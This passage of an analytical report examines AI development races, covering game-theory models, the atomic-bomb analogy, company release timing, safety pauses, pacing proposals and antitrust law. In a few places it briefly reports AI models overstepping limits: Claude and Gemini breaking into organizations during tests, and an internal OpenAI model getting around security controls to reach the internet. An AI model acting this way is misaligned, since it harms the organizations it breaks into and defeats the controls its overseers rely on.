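Only the capable, hostile laggard gambles. These numbers are illustrative, but they follow the pattern Stafford and his co-authors describe. They find that the shared risk falls if such a laggard catches up. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, however, a level race is the most dangerous kind if both sides know it is level. One likely reason for the difference is that a state that has caught up and can wait has a fair chance of winning later without gambling.

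If this model is right, the danger may be greatest when a hostile state learns that it is slightly behind. It could give up if a forecast showed it was too far behind to catch up, or wait if the forecast showed it was level.

Making the technology safer does not always help either, because states may start using a risky system once it becomes somewhat less likely to fail.

### The race against a German bomb

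The scientists who built the first atomic bombs feared that Germany would build one before they did. German officials had decided by the summer of 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme, so the race was much less close than the United States believed.

In the extreme case of the model, suppose the United States has a capability of 1.2, Germany has 0.2 and enmity is 0.9. If each side knows only its own capability, the risk of disaster is 37%. If both know the gap, the United States can choose full safety and still win.

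At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. The physicists accepted some remaining risk to the whole world, partly because they feared a German bomb.

Better information might have changed the US decision to start work on an atomic bomb. In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that such weapons might be possible. In a preprint of their article, Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

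Better information did not stop the Manhattan Project once it was under way. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project after learning that Germany had given up, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The Trinity test took place two months after Germany surrendered. By then the United States wanted the bomb for the war against Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

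The case therefore supports the claim that overestimating a rival can start a dangerous race, but gives little reason to expect that correcting the mistake later will end the race. A government that learned midway through an AI project that its rival was far behind might similarly find other reasons to continue at the same speed.

### How decisive is the AI race?

Nobody has measured m, the decisiveness of a race, for AI. That would require many similar races, with records of how far ahead each developer was and who won. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking instead at how certain researchers are about what it will take to succeed. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed so much that American officials could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb. The race had become more decisive,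 because extra effort was more likely to bring success.

AI research shows signs of both high and low decisiveness. Developers have found that training models with more computing power improves them fairly predictably, which favours whoever has the most chips. A small lead could also grow if it let one developer automate its research first. But better training methods can outweigh a lead in chips, and forecasts of when AI will reach particular milestones still differ by years.

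Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about rapid, certain progress could encourage states to cut back on safety. They cited a survey in which experts expected human-level AI to be decades away. AI has since progressed faster than forecasters expected, so that survey is a poor guide to what governments now believe. But rapid progress does not by itself make a race decisive, because if several developers improve quickly and keep overtaking one another, a small lead today is weak evidence of who will finish first.

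*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar contest function and argues that self-interest could lead countries to pause the development of superintelligence. In its model, a country that races accepts a safety level of 0.85 instead of 1 to gain speed over a rival that pauses. If the two countries start even and the technology is very predictable (an uncertainty of 0.05 in the model's units), racing raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 95%. If uncertainty is ten times greater, racing raises that chance only to 57%, and the gain may not be worth the added danger.

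AI forecasting could increase decisiveness as well as reveal who is ahead. If developers could use it to predict which experiments would succeed, they would depend less on luck, so a small lead would count for more. Forecasting might also show rivals that they were level, and in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a race is especially dangerous when decisiveness is high and rivals know they are level.

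If decisiveness rises as AI research matures, openness could be safer now than near the end of the race. But governments could not easily stop sharing information at the right moment. Their rivals would already know a great deal, and might take sudden secrecy as a sign that a breakthrough was close.

### Races in which rivals can respond

Openness looks more useful when rivals can watch each other and change speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. They think the results may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

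Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can at full speed. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms can either race or keep pace with safety research.

Suppose that safety research advances at 80% of the firms' top speed. A year of full-speed progress multiplies a firm's own profits by about 2.7 and its rival's by about 0.6. While the leader is ahead of safety, disaster strikes at a constant yearly rate. The paper's formulas then give the following results:

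| Yearly rate of disaster | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Racing |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
| Above 0.20 | Keeping pace with safety |

In the middle range, each firm can hold back because it expects that if it cheats, the other will start racing. But a firm can develop a model in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. If the disaster rate is 0.12 and the firms discount future profits at 0.8 a year, restraint lasts only if new models come out within about six and a half months of their development. If the disaster rate is 0.15, the limit is about 20 months.

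Openness about unreleased models therefore makes restraint easier in the middle range. It makes no difference to restraint at the lowest rates, where the firms race even if they can see everything, or at the highest, where they can keep pace despite any delay. But they may still race in the middle range, because neither gains by slowing down if it expects the other to keep racing.

Openness looks better in Fudenberg and Koh's model than in the earlier ones, partly because their firms start level and know it, so openness reveals cheating rather than who is stronger. The result also depends on each firm being able to catch up or retaliate. If one secret breakthrough won the race outright, a rival's response would come too late to deter it.

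AI advisors might also change which outcome rivals choose. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares language models with people in a game in which two companies repeatedly choose safe or unsafe development. An unsafe choice moves a company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, but raises its chance of losing everything it has earned. The models' choices were more extreme than people's. The game involved no real disaster, so it is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that advice from such models might not reproduce the mix of caution and risk-taking found among human officials.

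### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

A laggard may refuse to slow down if doing so would leave it permanently behind. In *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager propose a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

Sharing knowledge can persuade a laggard to stop racing when offering money would not. Suppose the laggard is two years behind and can threaten to rejoin the race only while it is less than four years behind. If the leader pays it to stop all research, the gap grows by a year every year. After two years the laggard can no longer make that threat, and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the money. If the leader instead shares enough knowledge to keep the gap at two years, the laggard can still rejoin, so the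 leader has a reason to keep sharing.

When the rewards of leading are high, the deal works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is close behind may prefer to try to win, while a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share anything. An accurate forecast could help rivals recognize that a deal is possible, but it could also end a deal by showing the leader that it no longer has anything to fear.

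Stafford and Trager find that the two sides don't need to monitor each other perfectly, as long as each still expects to lose more from a renewed race than it would gain by cheating.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return they get help with civilian nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although many more could build them. The treaty is only part of the explanation, because American promises of protection also gave allies less reason to want their own bombs.

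Sharing civilian technology can also help a country build weapons. In 1974, India, which never joined the treaty, carried out its first nuclear test using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The problem could be worse with AI, because the methods that make a model better at medicine or engineering may also make it better at weapons design. A leader could share only safety methods, such as ways to test models for dangerous abilities, but a laggard that wanted economic growth might not consider these enough in return.

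## Do AI companies hurry when they learn what competitors are about to release?

AI companies have sometimes hurried a release because of a competitor, but in autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held models back while Google kept releasing new ones. In theory, news about a competitor can speed a company up or slow it down, depending on what the company expected before. Showing that a company cut safety testing because of a particular competitor is much harder, since companies rarely publish their original plans.

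### How developers learn about one another

Any company can pay to use a competitor's model on the day it comes out, and can sometimes try it earlier. In spring 2024, an unnamed model did well on a website where the public compares chatbots, and OpenAI soon confirmed that it was a version of GPT-4o, which the company was about to release. Benchmark scores show how good a released model is, but not what its developer is training next.

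Employees carry some of that information with them when they change jobs. California law makes most non-compete agreements unenforceable, so an engineer can usually join a competitor but may not take trade secrets. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before he was due to join OpenAI.

Suppliers also learn about their customers' plans. In October 2025, Anthropic announced a deal to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, so Google knows roughly how much computing power it will supply to one of its main competitors.

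Developers can also train a model on the answers of a competitor's model, a method called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this with its Claude models. It said one of them, MiniMax, redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. Anthropic also said it noticed the copying before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic may have learned something about MiniMax's plans from the copying.

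Rumours are less reliable. In late November 2026, people in the industry were saying that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not confirm this and that some experts thought the claims were exaggerated. A competitor that acted on such a rumour might hurry to match a breakthrough that hadn't happened.

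### Why secrecy can slow a race

Suppose a company can release a model now and earn 6, or spend another month improving and testing it. After a month the model will earn 10 if no competitor has released first, but only 2 if one has. The company expects to earn more by waiting if it thinks the chance of a competitor releasing first is below 50%.

If the company thinks there is a 30% chance that its competitor is about to launch, it waits. An accurate leak of the competitor's plans would make it release immediately in that 30% of cases. If the company puts the chance at 70%, it releases immediately without a leak, and an accurate leak would persuade it to wait in the 30% of cases where the competitor was not about to launch. Accurate leaks can therefore make a company hurry or keep it from hurrying, depending on what it believed beforehand.

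This example leaves out the competitor's reaction. Economists call a contest a pre-emption game when each side chooses when to act and gains by acting first. In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) analyse one in which two firms each improve an invention in random steps, and either can end the race at any time by patenting what it has. They prove that, under certain conditions, the race ends sooner on average when each firm can see the other's progress.

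Suppose company B plans to release its model when its quality reaches 80 on some scale. If company A can see B's progress, A will release just before that, perhaps at 79. B can see A's progress too, so it plans to release at 78, and so on. If progress is secret, neither company knows whether the other is at 40 or 79, so each fears being beaten less and can wait longer.

Secrecy doesn't remove the fear that a competitor will release first. In the model, the longer neither firm releases, the more each worries that the other is about to, so each hurries and settles for a smaller improvement.

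In the model, leaks and espionage lead firms to patent smaller inventions earlier. Hopenhayn and Squintani think this, along with changes in the law, may help explain why patenting has accelerated since the mid-1980s. They also point out that mechanical and chemical firms, which probably know more about each other's research, file many patents that are rarely cited. Computing and communications firms file fewer patents, but theirs are cited more often. This pattern fits the theory but does not test it directly.

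Firms in the model also stop research earlier when continuing it is expensive, and later when launching is expensive. An AI company with high research costs would therefore be tempted to release early. If a government made it pay for thorough tests before each launch, the company would have a reason to wait for a bigger improvement.

In the basic patent-race model, the race ends with the first patent, whereas an AI company can release an AI model and keep racing. The patent-race model also doesn't include disasters. An earlier release is more dangerous only if the company saves time by cutting safety work rather than features.

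### When a competitor fails

News of a competitor's failure can slow a race. Drug companies often drop a project after a competitor abandons one that uses similar technology, even though they then have less reason to fear being beaten. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) cites this finding and analyses what happens when firms can hide their failures.

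Suppose two companies are considering the same new kind of product, which is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product never fails a test, while a bad one has a 50% chance of failing each company's tests in any month. Launching costs 0.8. The first company to launch earns 1 if the product is good, and the other earns nothing. A company should therefore launch only if it is at least 80% sure that the product is good.

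If companies have to publish failures, a month in which neither company reports one raises the chance that the product is good from 50% to 80%, at which point both are ready to launch. If failures are secret, a company can rely only on its own tests and needs at least two months to become equally sure. It also has to consider why its competitor has not launched, since the competitor may have found a fault and quietly given up.

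Publishing failures therefore speeds up both learning and launching. In this example, the launched product has a 20% chance of being bad whether or not failures are published. Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that when the winner takes everything, competition eliminates the entire benefit of sharing failures. They recommend making the contest less winner-take-all before requiring more disclosure.

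They also find that a firm known to disclose less than its competitor has an advantage. This may matter for reports of AI accidents, since a company that publishes quickly helps competitors avoid its mistakes and may get less help in return. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had broken into three organizations during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Gemini broke into three companies in May, and that Google disclosed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

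But an AI accident can also harm people outside the industry, who do not appear in the model. They may benefit from disclosure even if the companies don't.

### Did companies hurry in practice?

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model. A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its o3-mini model on 31 January, but Altman had already said in December that it would come out around the end of January, so this release is not evidence of haste.

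A clearer change came in early February, when OpenAI began to show users more of o3-mini's reasoning, as DeepSeek already did with R1. OpenAI had invited outside safety researchers in December to test the model, and it published safety results when it released it. This does not suggest that OpenAI cut testing because of R1, though it does not prove that the testing was thorough.

Competition may instead have shortened testing gradually. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some people testing OpenAI's newest models were given only days for the work, compared with months for earlier models, and blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

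The strongest case of haste followed Google's release of Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. About two weeks later, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that some employees had asked for more time to improve the model but executives had gone ahead. Fidji Simo, a senior executive, said the model had been in development for months and the code red was not the reason for its release that week.

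Altman's memo shows that a competitor's success changed OpenAI's priorities. The reported request for more time was about improving the model, and was not a complaint that the company had skipped safety tests.

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes. According to TechCrunch, both had planned to launch at the same hour, and Anthropic then moved its launch forward by 15 minutes. That change was too small to affect testing. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, later accused OpenAI of releasing its model without safeguards that its own rules required, which OpenAI denied. Even if the accusation was correct, it would not show that OpenAI skipped the safeguards because of Anthropic's launch.

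AI companies released another cluster of models in early September 2026, but this is weak evidence that they reacted to one another, because launches can coincide by chance. If three companies each released ten models a year on randomly chosen working days, the chance that two particular companies would share at least one launch day in a year would be about 34%, and the chance that at least one of the three pairs would do so would be about 70%.

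Companies can also launch at almost the same time without any leak, because each fears that the others are about to launch. To show that an announcement caused a release, an outsider would need to know what release date the company had planned before it heard the news, and which tests it had planned to finish by that date.

The leading AI companies are strongly tempted to react to competitors' release plans because they are so close to one another. In a November 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the top American developers are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If he is right, a company could lose the lead by delaying a few weeks.

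### Safety rules that depend on competitors

Some companies' safety rules depend on their competitors' progress. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI itself would have to forecast that chance to know when the promise applied.

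AI companies' later safety rules have tended to loosen their obligations when competitors are careless or close behind. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and that it would announce any adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

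In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the revised policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The argument is that a pause by one careful company may achieve little if less careful ones keep going.

Under rules like Anthropic's, information about competitors can determine whether a company pauses. Suppose a company has found a danger in its new model and will pause only if it is at least three months ahead. It thinks its lead is five months, so it pauses. A report that the lead is only two months would end the pause even though the danger is the same, and if the report were wrong, the company would have taken the risk unnecessarily.

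If every company has such a rule and the leader is never more than two months ahead, none of them ever has to pause. Exceptions for careless competitors can also trigger one another. If company A relaxes a safeguard because it believes company B has done so, B can then use A's decision to justify relaxing its own. A mistaken report about one company could therefore lower standards at several.

### Delays that went ahead anyway

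AI companies have sometimes slowed down despite the fear of falling behind. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU reports that the company said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorized behaviour. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model got around security controls and gained internet access.

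According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model from February to June, probably giving up much of a lead of several months. This fits the theory that a company with a clear lead can more easily wait.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Nolan reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said that no accident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer.

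The pause was only partial. Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic had also released updates to its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

If a competitor believes such an announcement, it has less reason to rush. In the earlier example, a company that puts the chance of being beaten at 70% releases immediately. If a credible delay by its competitor lowers that chance to 20%, the company can spend the extra month on testing. It could also use the time to overtake the competitor that paused.

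Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check the pause, because they never saw the original November date and will not see training begin. But the post notes that Anthropic had mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its stock-market prospectus, filed on 26 October. That disclosure is more convincing than a blog post because a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal penalties.

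The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay, because the company was joining the MSCI stock indexes that day and funds that track them had to buy its shares.

News about competitors can spread good practices too. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but argues that Anthropic is also encouraging others to race towards superintelligence. He considers even its best safety practices inadequate.

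### Proposals to slow down together

On 12 September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026).

As a first step, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside each leading company. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, groups such as METR, which tests AI systems, would get continuing access to a company's systems and training, much as an employee does. An evaluator who worked in several companies could tell each one whether the others were keeping to a common limit without revealing how their models worked. That access would also make the evaluator a possible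 source of leaks.

Evaluators would also need to be independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* claims that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that depended on such a contract might hesitate to report bad news. The article also objects that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

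In his November essay, Amodei called for a law to make some of these measures compulsory. The law would require evaluators, independent tests and risk assessments, and would limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety work.

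The length of the wait matters most if AI becomes very good at research. If building a new model took almost no time, a 14-day wait would allow about 26 generations a year, while a 90-day wait would allow about four. If only one company waits, its competitors can gain up to 14 days on it with each generation. Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work.

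Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day. They want to limit how far AI can surpass human intelligence and to raise that limit as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that it could manage the risks before moving to the next level. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that developers calculate it differently, which makes competitors hard to compare, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The proposal does not specify what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

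### What competitors may legally agree

In the United States, a company can slow down on its own, but an agreement with competitors to do so may be illegal. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts applying the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, could treat such a deal as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Another law gives some joint research partial protection.

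Hopenhayn and Squintani's model shows why safety and antitrust law conflict over agreements to pace releases. When each firm's reward depends only on its own invention, the firms wait longest if they act as a single team, because neither fears that the other will move first. Supporters of pacing want this longer wait, but for customers it is the work of a cartel that keeps better products off the market.

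Whether companies hurry may depend on the type of information they exchange. Companies that shared methods for detecting dangerous behaviour could still compete over when to launch. Sharing launch dates would give them less reason to rush, but would also make it easier for them to avoid competing.

Amodei wrote that AI companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate, and he asked for a narrow one that would let them discuss joint limits. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. Within days of Amodei's September essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The consumers would have to show an actual agreement, since similar decisions by separate companies are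 not enough.

The request for an antitrust exemption has met resistance. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies approached Congress and federal regulators. The phrase "moat-digging" implies that the companies want protection from new competitors. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies share that worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the company he thinks is winning proposes it.

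A legal limit would make a private agreement unnecessary and would also bind companies that did not want to cooperate. Critics reply that large companies could more easily afford to comply, so the rules might still protect them from smaller competitors. Lawyers and economists have not settled whether safety cooperation needs an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce put that question to a panel of contributors in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) on 17 November.

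For now, the companies' main joint commitments are in a voluntary accord with the White House. On 3 December officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set dates for carrying it out. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones announced that day limits how quickly a company can train or release its next model.
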